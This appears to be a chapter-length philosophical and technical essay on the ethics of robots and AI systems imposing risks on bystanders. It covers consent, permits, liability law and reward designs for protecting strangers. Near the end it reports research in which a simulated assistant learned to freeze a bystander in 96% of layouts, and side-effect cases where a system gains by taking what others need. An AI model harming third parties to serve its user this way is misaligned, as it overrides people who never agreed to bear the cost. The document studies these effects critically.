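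The account also offers little guidance on infants and animals, who could hardly control a company's decisions under any arrangement. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this and suggest that endangering a baby may be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. That seems right, so a town can't rely on participation alone. A council of able-bodied adults might also vote to let robots block a ramp, so people who use wheelchairs need some protection against the majority.

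Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's proposal the condition that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination. In the robot town, pedestrians would need a way to challenge the company's decisions before anyone gets hurt, and the company would have to face real penalties if it ignored them. Lawsuits like Trudy Perez's and recalls like Tesla's already provide some of this control by making it more expensive to endanger people. They do less to limit the company's power to impose risks at will, because the company still chooses the speed and the route until someone stops it.

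## Consent, and what can replace it

Residents of Chandler complained that nobody had asked them before self-driving cars appeared on their streets. The obvious remedy is to ask for their consent, which can make permissible what would otherwise be a serious wrong, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her open. If every pedestrian in Chandler agreed to share the streets with the cars, the company would hardly need another justification.

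### Why passers-by can't consent one by one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in medicine requires that the patient understand what the treatment involves, agree to it voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. Consent also covers an act only under a certain description, so a pedestrian who agreed to robots that travel at walking pace would not have agreed to faster ones after a software update.

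Passers-by may meet none of the conditions for consent. They seldom know what a robot can detect or how often it injures people, and a toddler can't make such a decision. Refusing is often not a real option, since a pedestrian who wants to avoid the robots may have to give up the street that leads to work. People who live on the robots' route are even worse off. They are somewhat like the residents of live-in laboratories (homes that double as test sites), whom Mollen (2023) describes as perpetually exposed to experiments.

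The company also can't tell whom to ask. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, calls this the identification problem. It is worse when the experimenter has less control over the setting. Facebook could list every account in an experiment on its users' moods, and Amazon could name the warehouse staff working beside a test robot. Dutch police who tested crowd-calming technology in a nightlife street in Eindhoven had no list of the people there. Chatbots are an odd case, because the user knows who the sister in the quarrel is, but the company couldn't ask for her consent without revealing the conversation.

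Suppose the company could somehow contact all 100,000 pedestrians and had to stop if any of them refused. If one person in 1,000 is inclined to refuse, and people decide independently, the chance that everyone agrees is

$$0.999^{100{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

Even if only one person in 100,000 is inclined to refuse, the chance of unanimous agreement is 37%. A veto also rewards people who hold out. The customers gain $200,000 a year in total, so the last pedestrian to sign could demand almost all of it. Each resident could also veto the delivery vans, and then nobody would get deliveries at all. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) rejects individual consent for new technology partly because one person could block it however much it benefited everyone else.

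Medicine can give patients a veto because a patient who refuses treatment usually bears most of the consequences herself. Even in medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent is most clearly required when the intrusion on someone's body or private sphere is substantial and refusal doesn't put other people in severe danger. A robot that passes two metres away at walking pace is hardly a substantial intrusion and may need no consent. A robot that keeps forcing people off the pavement is much harder to excuse, and its operator needs some other form of permission.

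### Tacit consent

People consent tacitly when they agree through what they do. In 1689 the philosopher John Locke argued that travelling on a country's highways was enough to give tacit consent to its government. A robot company could similarly claim that anyone who walks down a street with robots on it has accepted them.

Tacit consent can justify risks in a place that people enter knowingly and could easily avoid. A visitor who walks past a clear warning sign into a hall of moving robots at a technology fair has little ground for complaint about an ordinary bump. (The sign wouldn't excuse a robot with faulty brakes, which no visitor would expect.)

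A public street is different because people need it. In 1748, David Hume replied to Locke's kind of argument with the example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. He can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. A pedestrian's alternatives are less extreme, but a wheelchair user with one accessible route to the shops may have few. Tacit consent also requires people to notice what they are supposedly agreeing to. In the field study that *Peek into the 'White-Box'* describes, most people walked past the robot without noticing it.

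### Hypothetical consent

A company might instead argue that pedestrians would agree if it could ask them. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake, and this seems to help make the transfusion permissible. In another case, a woman is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a stranger who doesn't speak her language holds her back. She hasn't agreed to this and may protest, but she would agree if she knew the bridge was unstable.

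These examples support emergency help for the sake of the person helped. On the same grounds, a robot could block a pedestrian's path to keep her from stepping in front of a lorry. The examples give much less support to exposing her to a risk for someone else's benefit, such as getting lunch.

Critics object that hypothetical consent isn't consent. Enoch compares it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. A second objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons people would have for agreeing. Applied to the robots, Enoch's version of this argument runs:

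1. The robots are permissible because pedestrians would consent to them.
2. Pedestrians would consent because the robots are safer than vans.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. The robots are therefore permissible because they are safer than vans.
5. Hypothetical consent does no work in justifying them.

The argument is a useful check on companies. If a company claims that people would accept its robots because they are safer than vans, it should publish the injury rates and let people examine them. Enoch allows that what people would agree to may still be evidence of what is right, even when it isn't what makes it right. A good survey of pedestrians could provide such evidence.

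Enoch thinks hypothetical consent sometimes does more than this, and separates two concerns that people group together as autonomy. Nonalienation means that what happens to a person fits her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. Suppose the unconscious patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse blood. A transfusion would conflict with her deep commitments even though she can't say no, so what she would have said seems to matter.

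According to Enoch, hypothetical consent can answer the concern about alienation but not the one about sovereignty. This is a problem for the robot company because it mainly faces the concern about sovereignty. Few pedestrians have deep commitments about delivery robots, and the parents in Chandler were objecting that they had been given no say, which is still true even if the company correctly predicted that they would have said yes.

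### Consent by a proxy

A proxy decides or speaks for another person. Medicine relies on proxies when patients cannot make their own decisions, and this works fairly well because the proxy usually knows the patient and is supposed to serve the patient's interests. A parent can therefore accept the risks of an operation that a child needs. It is less clear that a parent may accept a risk to the child when the benefit, such as cheaper deliveries, goes to the neighbours.

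Van de Poel discusses how the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger apply informed consent to technology. They require the developer to widely share the information a rational person would need, in an understandable form. A group must then consent on behalf of many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to risk. For example, a local organisation of wheelchair users could accept robots on condition that the robots never stop on a dropped kerb.

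An agreement between a company and an organisation representing wheelchair users gives the company good evidence about what wheelchair users need. The organisation can also give permission on behalf of members who have authorised it to negotiate for them. Wheelchair users who never joined have not given it that authority, even if the terms suit them.

Van de Poel points out that Martin and Schinzinger don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member still has a veto, though the group is smaller. In a group of 50 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing, everyone agrees only 8% of the time. If a majority is enough, the procedure is a vote, and the outvoted members haven't consented. The information people need in order to consent may not exist either, because nobody knows all the risks of a technology that has barely been used.

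### Permits and elected bodies

Voting is easier to defend as a replacement for individual consent than as a form of it. An elected council already sets speed limits and decides where cafés may put tables, and it can issue a permit for robots in the same way. Van de Poel accepts approval by democratically legitimate bodies as a collective replacement for informed consent.

A permit can justify using a shared space in a way that some residents dislike. It also partly answers the complaint about domination if the council can set conditions on the permit and withdraw it. Suppose a council allows 20 robots for six months, caps their speed and requires monthly injury reports. A resident who voted against that council still has a way to object and a fixed date when the council must reconsider the permit.

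The main objection is that a majority can sacrifice a minority. If 95% of residents like the robots, a council may tolerate them blocking ramps that the other 5% depend on. Children and visitors also bear the risk but have no vote. Van de Poel therefore adds requirements to protect vulnerable people and share hazards fairly.

A permit, then, can give a company the right to use the pavement without giving it the right to impose every burden that follows. Similarly, a driving licence allows someone to drive through a town, but a pedestrian they injure can still demand compensation. The wheelchair user should still have a claim to a clear ramp even when the company has a permit.

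### Deployment as an experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing it is then an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. Prediction is of limited help because of what the technology scholar David Collingridge called the control dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unclear, but it may be too entrenched to change by the time they are clear.

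Van de Poel's answer is to introduce such technology gradually, under 16 conditions derived from principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Learn what you can by other means first; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; keep the set-up flexible; don't undermine society's resilience |
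| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get democratic approval; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or, failing that, compensate for it |

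A robot company can meet many of these conditions without identifying anyone. It can begin with a few robots and stop them all if something goes wrong. The right to withdraw is harder to provide on a public pavement, because it raises the same problem as individual consent. A town could offer something close to it by keeping robots off one of every two parallel streets, so that people could avoid them by taking a short detour.

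The condition about benefits is fairly weak, since nearly every company can expect its product to benefit somebody. Van de Poel doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks because neither can be measured well for a very new technology. That reason stops applying as experience accumulates. Waymo has driven enough miles for researchers to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers, so its taxis are much less experimental in that respect than they were. A major software change or a new city would bring back some of the uncertainty.

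Road tests show what can happen when a company ignores these precautions. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mollen, neither Uber nor the state had made the public aware of the experiment. Millar and Heppner (2023) point out in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, saying that this reduced the potential for erratic behaviour. A researcher at an insurance industry institute thought the system might have prevented the death. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

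Millar and Heppner compare such tests with vaccine trials and borrow three rules from medicine:

- **Informed consent.** The company tells people that they are part of a test, explains its purpose and risks, and gives them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care.** The company doesn't take away existing protection in order to test something new.
- **Adverse event reporting.** The company reports harm publicly, and testing stops if harm passes an agreed limit.

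The comparison with vaccines is limited because a vaccine trial can mostly confine its risks to volunteers, whereas a self-driving car can't be trained to handle ordinary pedestrians without eventually driving near some. The consent rule is therefore still just as hard to follow.

The standard-of-care rule suits bystanders much better, because Uber could have left Volvo's braking system on without identifying Herzberg in advance. Two braking systems can interfere with each other, so Uber's worry about erratic behaviour might have been a reason to redesign the test. Medical guidelines allow researchers to withhold an established treatment if evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good. By that standard, Uber needed evidence that its software protected pedestrians at least as well as Volvo's.

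Reporting rules don't depend on names either. In the robot town, the company predicts 0.1 serious injuries a year. If injuries happen independently and that figure is right, the chance of two or more in a year is

$$1 - e^{-0.1}(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.005.$$

A council could therefore suspend the service after two serious injuries in a year. The rule would wrongly stop an honest company about once in 200 years, but would often catch one whose robots were 20 times as dangerous as it had claimed.

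### Research rules for bystanders

University researchers already work under rules about bystanders. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, a University of Sydney team put a robot on campus for 15.5 hours and staged moments when it got stuck at a puddle. The researchers labelled it "on delivery" so that passers-by would take it for a working delivery robot. Two of them secretly controlled it while a camera about five metres away filmed whoever came past.

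Interviewees gave verbal consent after they had met the robot. The researchers did not seek consent from passers-by caught on video, but blurred features that could identify them. A university ethics committee had approved the study. The reported foot traffic implies about 13,000 passings, compared with 45 interviews, so the great majority of people on film had not consented.

This seems reasonable for a slow robot and a blurred video. Stopping thousands of commuters to ask permission would have bothered them more than the filming did. The committee and the blurring protected them without depending on their consent.

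The people who helped the robot are a slightly harder case. Four said they helped because they thought the robot would learn from it, but people were steering the robot. They could refuse an interview afterwards, but by then they had taken part under a false impression. That matters little when the staged problem is a puddle on a campus, but it would matter more if the problem had put somebody near traffic.

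A company that ran the same robot as a commercial trial might not need an ethics committee, even though pedestrians would run the same risk. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that rules for research often depend on who does it and who pays, so privately funded tests are exempt from many requirements that apply to publicly funded ones. This difference also lets a university and a company working together move the awkward parts of a project to the partner with fewer obligations. Mollen argues for making the rules consistent.

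Simply extending the medical rules to companies wouldn't work, because researchers can't debrief people they can't find, exclude vulnerable people they don't recognise or compensate victims who don't know that an experiment harmed them. Independent review before a test, and public notices with a contact number afterwards, would solve some of these problems.

### Paying the people who get hurt

If a company can't ask people beforehand, it can at least promise to pay those it injures. Endörfer tests this idea with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each victim, or 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to anyone who gets hurt. Either scheme should cost about $5 million.

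Before the accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to Jeb. Ex ante contractualism judges a principle by people's prospects beforehand, so under it he has no reason to reject the scheme that leaves him with 50 cents and one arm. If the airlines raised the payment to a dollar, he would have reason to prefer that scheme. Endörfer calls this result callous and thinks it counts heavily against the theory.

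Endörfer's objection still holds if people fear disaster and would rather be insured. Suppose a dollar after losing an arm is worth ten times as much to Jeb as a dollar today. He would then want $5 beforehand instead of 50 cents. Paying everyone $5 would cost $50 million, compared with $5 million for paying only the victims. Contractualists wouldn't object to the higher total, because they don't add up costs across people. Divided among 100 million passengers, the more expensive scheme costs each of them 50 cents instead of 5, and nobody can seriously complain about the extra 45 cents.

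Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured person when they can do so at little sacrifice. Endörfer answers that if the duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb still loses his livelihood. If it requires enough help to make up for the arm, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and can then permit air travel. The main argument for the ex ante view, that the ex post view forbids too much, would then fail.

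The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Jeb would still get his money under a generous duty to help, even if accepting that duty left ex ante contractualists with one less argument against their rivals. They could also apply Frick's requirement that people justify each voluntary step at the time they take it. Once Jeb is lying in his field, refusing to pay is a new step, and it is hard to justify to him. But Endörfer does show that people's prospects beforehand can't by themselves explain why the money should go to Jeb.

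Whether payment makes a risk permissible or only repairs the damage depends partly on when the company commits to paying. On Endörfer's ex post view, guaranteed compensation can help make a useful activity permissible, because the victim isn't left with a far greater burden than anyone else. In the robot town, the guarantee would cost each customer about $2.50 a year. A company that makes no such promise and pays only after a lawsuit repairs some of the harm, but pedestrians had no guarantee while they bore the risk.

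Some conduct is wrong even if everyone it harms is reliably compensated. Endörfer imagines a person who loads five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aims at strangers' legs, pulls the trigger once and fully compensates anyone who is hit. Nobody should accept a rule that allows this. A company that knowingly sends robots up a wheelchair ramp at full speed comes uncomfortably close to doing the same thing, even if it has a compensation fund ready.

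Money also can't compensate the dead. Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists can still permit a deadly activity if banning it would cause more deaths, as with ambulances that break traffic rules in emergencies. Robots could pass this test if they replaced more dangerous vans, but not if they foreseeably killed someone and only replaced a walk to the sandwich shop.

### How liability reaches the developer

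Liability law can make the moral claim to compensation enforceable. In 1962 a nearly new Rambler crossed a Californian highway and hit an oncoming car, whose occupants had bought nothing from the manufacturer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed them to rely on strict product liability, which requires proof that a defect caused the injury but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because they can't inspect the car or choose a reputable maker as buyers can.

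The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Any individual, including a bystander, can claim for the kinds of damage it covers. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects that come from updates under its control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, such as camera footage that an injured pedestrian needs to support a claim, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

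This gives developers a financial reason to care about people who never rated anything. If every victim in the robot town recovers in full, the company expects to pay $50,000 a year. A lower speed limit that cost $15,000 and halved the injuries would save it $25,000 in payments, so the company would adopt it. If victims recover only a fraction $q$ of their losses, the saving shrinks to $25,000q$, and the company adopts the limit only when $q$ is above 0.6.

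A court judgment changes a reward model only if engineers translate the expected liability into a penalty, a safety rule or new training data. They may also write better disclaimers, which don't protect a pedestrian who never agreed to them.

### Harms that never become a bill

Liability works badly for small harms spread over many people. Suppose the robots delay each pedestrian by five minutes a year. At $13.30 an hour, the US government's value for travel time, that costs each person $1.11 and the whole town about $111,000, more than twice the expected cost of the injuries. Yet nobody will hire a lawyer over $1.11. Collective lawsuits can combine small claims, but only if there is a legal wrong and a record of who suffered it.

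Even full payment for injuries wouldn't make robots polite to pedestrians. With 300 encounters per pedestrian a year, the expected injury cost is about 0.17 cents per encounter. A customer's time at the same hourly rate is worth 0.37 cents a second, so saving the customer half a second would outweigh the expected injury cost of an encounter.

Companies also pay nothing for many of the harms their chatbots and software agents cause. The EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under it. Suzanne Adams's estate can sue over her death, but a sister who never receives an apology has no grounds to sue.

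The next obstacle is proving causation. Suppose a town normally has ten serious falls a year on its pavements, and the number rises to 14 after robots arrive. The robots probably caused about four of the falls, but if nobody saw what happened, the chance that a robot caused any particular fall is only 4 in 14, or 29%. A court that requires proof that a robot more likely than not caused the fall would reject all 14 claims, and the company would avoid about $2 million in damages. If falls rose to 25, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 people might win, including the ten who would have fallen anyway. Rules that make operators keep and disclose footage would reduce both kinds of error.

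Finally, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update injures 100 people, causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but a company with $2 million in assets expects to pay only $20,000. It would save money by not buying a $100,000 safeguard that would remove the danger. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer covered the full $50 million and charged much less to companies with the safeguard. The EU directive also allows member states to use compensation schemes when the liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme would pay the victims, but it gives companies no reason to install the safeguard unless they fund it according to the risks they create.

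## Training systems to protect people whose wishes are unknown

Liability makes a company pay for harm to strangers after it happens. A developer can also build the cost of disturbing strangers into training, without asking them anything. The usual way is to estimate how a person would fare under some baseline, such as the robot standing still, and to penalise the system for leaving the person worse off than that:

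$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{baseline}} - W_{\text{actual}}\big).$$

Here $W$ measures how well the person fares, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $W$ depends only on how quickly a pedestrian reaches the corner, which takes 22 seconds if the robot stops and 24 if it cuts across. The robot then receives a penalty of $2\lambda$ for cutting across, even if no rater noticed the pedestrian. But since nobody has asked the pedestrian what matters to her, the developer has to guess what $W$ should measure.

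### Staying out of a pedestrian's way

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, trained an indoor robot to change people's movements as little as possible. They first trained a model to predict where a pedestrian will walk, given the person's recent path and the robot's past and future path. During the robot's own training, this model makes two predictions at each moment. One is the pedestrian's path $\hat h_i$ if the robot does what it plans to do, and the other is the path $\hat h_i^{\text{stop}}$ if the robot stops where it is. The penalty is the average squared gap between them over the next eight steps:

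$$J_{\text{cp}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(\hat h_i^{\text{stop}} - \hat h_i\big)^2.$$

Suppose a pedestrian would walk straight on if the robot stopped. If the robot keeps going, the model predicts that she will be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres off that line at six of the eight steps, and on it at the other two. The penalty is then $0.28/8 = 0.035$. A swerve twice as wide quadruples the penalty, because the gap is squared.

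Another term protects personal space, which the researchers set at 0.45 metres around the person plus 0.25 metres for the robot. With $d_i$ as the distance between them, capped at 0.7 metres, the term is

$$J_{\text{ps}} = \min_i |0.7 - d_i|.$$

As printed, this formula uses the smallest intrusion, so a robot that is outside the zone at even one step gets no penalty. The researchers' description suggests they meant the closest approach, in which case the formula should use the largest intrusion. The full objective adds $10 J_{\text{cp}}$ and $100 J_{\text{ps}}$ to the usual penalties for missing the goal, colliding and driving jerkily.

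The training data came from two robots built on Roomba vacuum cleaners, which drove around three university buildings for 75 hours and interacted with people more than 4,000 times. Hirose and colleagues then compared three policies over 15 real runs each, asking pedestrians to walk around the robot so that each policy faced similar encounters.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
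|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties for disturbing people | 80% | 20 | 6 | 85 s |
| Both penalties, ordinary data | 67% | 8 | 11 | 85 s |
| Both penalties, data rich in close encounters | 100% | 1 | 2 | 58 s |

The drop from 20 collisions to one is large, and 17 people who walked around the robot without knowing which policy it was using rated the last version best on all four questions. But the researchers added the two penalties together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting people's paths and how much from keeping a distance.

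The data rich in close encounters came from a robot that earned extra reward for approaching people. Getting closer reduced the predictions' squared error by about 13%, but it meant approaching people in order to train a robot to leave them alone. Berkeley's ethics committee decided that the study didn't meet the federal definition of human subjects research. That seems tolerable for a modified vacuum cleaner in an office corridor. A delivery company that copied the method would be sending heavier machines towards people who walk with sticks, and it would do better to recruit volunteers for the close encounters.

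When several people are in view, the training penalty depends only on the nearest one who is moving. A robot could spare that person a small swerve by forcing two people behind her against a wall, and the effect on them would not add to the penalty. The penalty would also exclude a wheelchair user waiting for the robot to leave a ramp if somebody else was walking past. The researchers acknowledge that handling groups will need better objectives.

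*Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) extends parts of this approach with a simulated robot that is penalised when pedestrians within three metres deviate from their paths. In a scenario where a circle of pedestrians closed in on the robot, an older collision-avoidance method did best, probably because the robot's training hadn't included anything similar.

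Any such penalty depends on accurate predictions of how pedestrians move. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns separately how pedestrians respond to robots, obstacles, companions and other people. On the paper's own recordings, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.74 metres over paths lasting about nine seconds, compared with 1.12 metres for an older model. That average error is larger than most swerves a robot causes. The difference between the model's predictions for a moving robot and a stopped one may be more accurate than either prediction alone, since some errors cancel out, but nobody can check it directly because each recorded walk includes only one of the two situations.

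A study of robots that guide people ran into the same problem. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) altered recorded robot paths, and raters found the robots more competent on the altered paths. But the researchers didn't know how the person following the robot would have responded to the new path, so they reused the person's original movements. In some clips, this made the robot seem to leave its follower behind.

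### What the next person can still do

A robot can also harm people who arrive after it has finished. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add to a system's reward the value that other people could still obtain from the state in which it leaves the world. Leaving out the discount for delay, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{own}} + \alpha \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $s'$ is the final state and $V(s')$ is how well someone could do from that state. $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ describes the people who come next, and $\alpha$ is a "caring coefficient".

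Suppose a delivery robot can wait for its next job on a dropped kerb or drive for five more seconds to a spot beside a wall. There is a 2% chance that the next passer-by is a wheelchair user, who would lose 600 seconds to a detour if the robot blocked the kerb. Anyone else would lose nothing. The expected loss is 12 seconds, so the robot drives on if $12\alpha > 5$, or $\alpha$ is above about 0.42. A more cautious version of the formula replaces the expected loss with the loss to the possible passer-by who would fare worst, so the robot drives on if $600\alpha > 5$, or $\alpha$ is above about 0.008.

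The robot doesn't need to know who is coming, but it relies on the developer to list the people who might pass by. If the list contains no wheelchair users, the robot parks on the ramp in both versions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that developers could build the list by watching the environment, running simulations or asking a crowd, but they don't attempt it.

In one test of the idea, two simulated workers on a grid each have to make a box, and doing so requires the only key to a factory. The first worker learns with a caring coefficient, while the second follows fixed rules. Because both work at the same time, the first worker's reward includes a share of the second's as they go along.

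| Caring coefficient | First worker's reward | Second worker's reward | Total | What the first worker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on the way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the second worker go first |

The first worker loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second worker go first loses the first worker 8 and spares the second 8, so it is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ exceeds 1, and the total loss stays the same. In this example, a system that cares very little about others already prevents nearly all of the avoidable loss, because the two workers' interests barely conflict. Interests conflict more on a narrow pavement, where somebody often has to wait.

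Caring a lot about one person can also hurt another. In another of the researchers' examples, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the system walks around it. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 units building a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer path too. (The developer therefore also has to choose welfare weights for the people affected.)

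The basic formula rewards a system for helping people as well as for not harming them. To reward only the avoidance of harm, the researchers replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the state before the system acted. Their example is a doll that several people will want to play with. A system using the basic formula moves the doll closer to most of them, while a system that considers the worst case shortens the longest walk anyone has to make to reach it. A system rewarded only for avoiding harm leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would put it further from one person.

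Other side-effect penalties protect only the system's own future options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward a system for staying able to complete other tasks later. A system that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it, so it loses some of this reward. This protects people to the extent that they need the same things as the system. A robot parked on a dropped kerb can drive off at any time, so blocking a wheelchair user's route doesn't reduce its future options or its reward for keeping them.

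A system that protects its own options may harm people to keep them. If a person is eating sushi, the system will not be able to use the sushi later, so it has an incentive to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by giving credit for a future task only if the task would also have been possible had the system followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. If $n$ is the number of steps needed to reach a goal from the current state, and $n'$ is the number needed from the state the default would have produced, the credit is $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. By default the person eats the sushi, so for any task that needs it, $n'$ is infinite and the credit is zero whether or not the system takes it. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when events are fully predictable.

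### Protecting a bystander's options

A developer who doesn't know where a bystander wants to go can still try to keep several routes open. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) was an early attempt to reward a robot in this way. Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use it to measure what an assistant that serves one person does to another. For a bystander $B$ in state $s$, looking $H$ steps ahead, they define it as

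$$E_B^H(s;\pi_A) = I\big(A^B_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\big).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the bystander's next $H$ actions provide about the resulting state, given the assistant's policy $\pi_A$. Suppose a bystander in a corridor is equally likely to go left, go right or stay. Each choice has a different result, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. If the assistant blocks the left exit, trying to go left has the same result as staying, and empowerment falls to 0.92 bits. If it blocks both exits, all three choices have the same result, and empowerment is zero.

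Adding up a bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps counting for less, gives $J_B$. An assistant disempowers the bystander if $J_B$ is lower with it than with a reference assistant:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0.$$

The paper's main theorem concerns tradeoff actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does differently. The theorem states that if

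$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}},$$

the assistant disempowers the bystander. Ten extra tradeoffs that each cost 0.5 outweigh gains of 3, for example, and leave a net loss of at least 2. This is closer to accounting than to a forecast, since it assumes a limit on the gains, and $\delta_U$ plays no part in the conclusion. Still, it directs attention to how often an assistant chooses harmful actions, which a developer can change, instead of how often the environment offers them.

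Yang and colleagues then tested assistants on five-by-five grids with walls, boxes, a user and a bystander. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. None of their rewards took the bystander into account. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
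|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% is the most striking result. The goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anybody. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so how badly the bystander fared depended on the objective as well as the surroundings.

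The rates from 43% to 61% are harder to interpret and may not reflect a consistent tendency to harm. The definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or hinder the bystander would score about 50%. The simulated people also never adapted to the assistant, whereas a real person would presumably complain or leave if a machine kept freezing them.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tested an objective that weighted both people's empowerment equally in another 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The method also needs a model of what each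 bystander can do, which is unrealistic on a busy street.

Empowerment doesn't require anyone to know what a bystander wants, which is both its appeal and its main weakness. Blocking a route that nobody wants counts as much as blocking the only route home if both leave the same number of options. A robot that frightens a pedestrian by passing too close may receive no penalty if every route stays open. Empowerment therefore handles blocked ramps and scarce meeting rooms much better than fear or insult.

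### The choice of baseline

Most of these methods count harm as a loss compared with a baseline, so what counts as harm depends on the baseline. The pedestrian, for example, reaches the corner in 22 seconds if the robot stops and 24 if it cuts across. Suppose she would need 20 seconds on an empty street and 21 if the robot moved aside.

| Robot's action | Pedestrian's time | Loss compared with a stopped robot | Loss compared with an empty street |
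|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts across | 24 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| Stops | 22 s | 0 s | 2 s |
| Moves aside | 21 s | 0 s | 1 s |

The penalty encourages the robot to move aside only if it compares the pedestrian's path with the one they would take on an empty street. SACSoN instead compares it with the path they would have taken around a stopped robot. Because the gap is squared, any change from that path is penalised, including a change to a shorter one, so the penalty could even discourage the robot from moving aside. A robot that has stopped on a dropped kerb gets no gap penalty for staying there, however long a wheelchair user waits. Hirose and colleagues chose the stopped robot for simplicity and note that a developer could use an absent robot instead. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) uses a baseline of this kind, measuring inconvenience against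 an ideal path with nobody else around. It measures the robot's inconvenience this way, but notes that earlier work measured people's.

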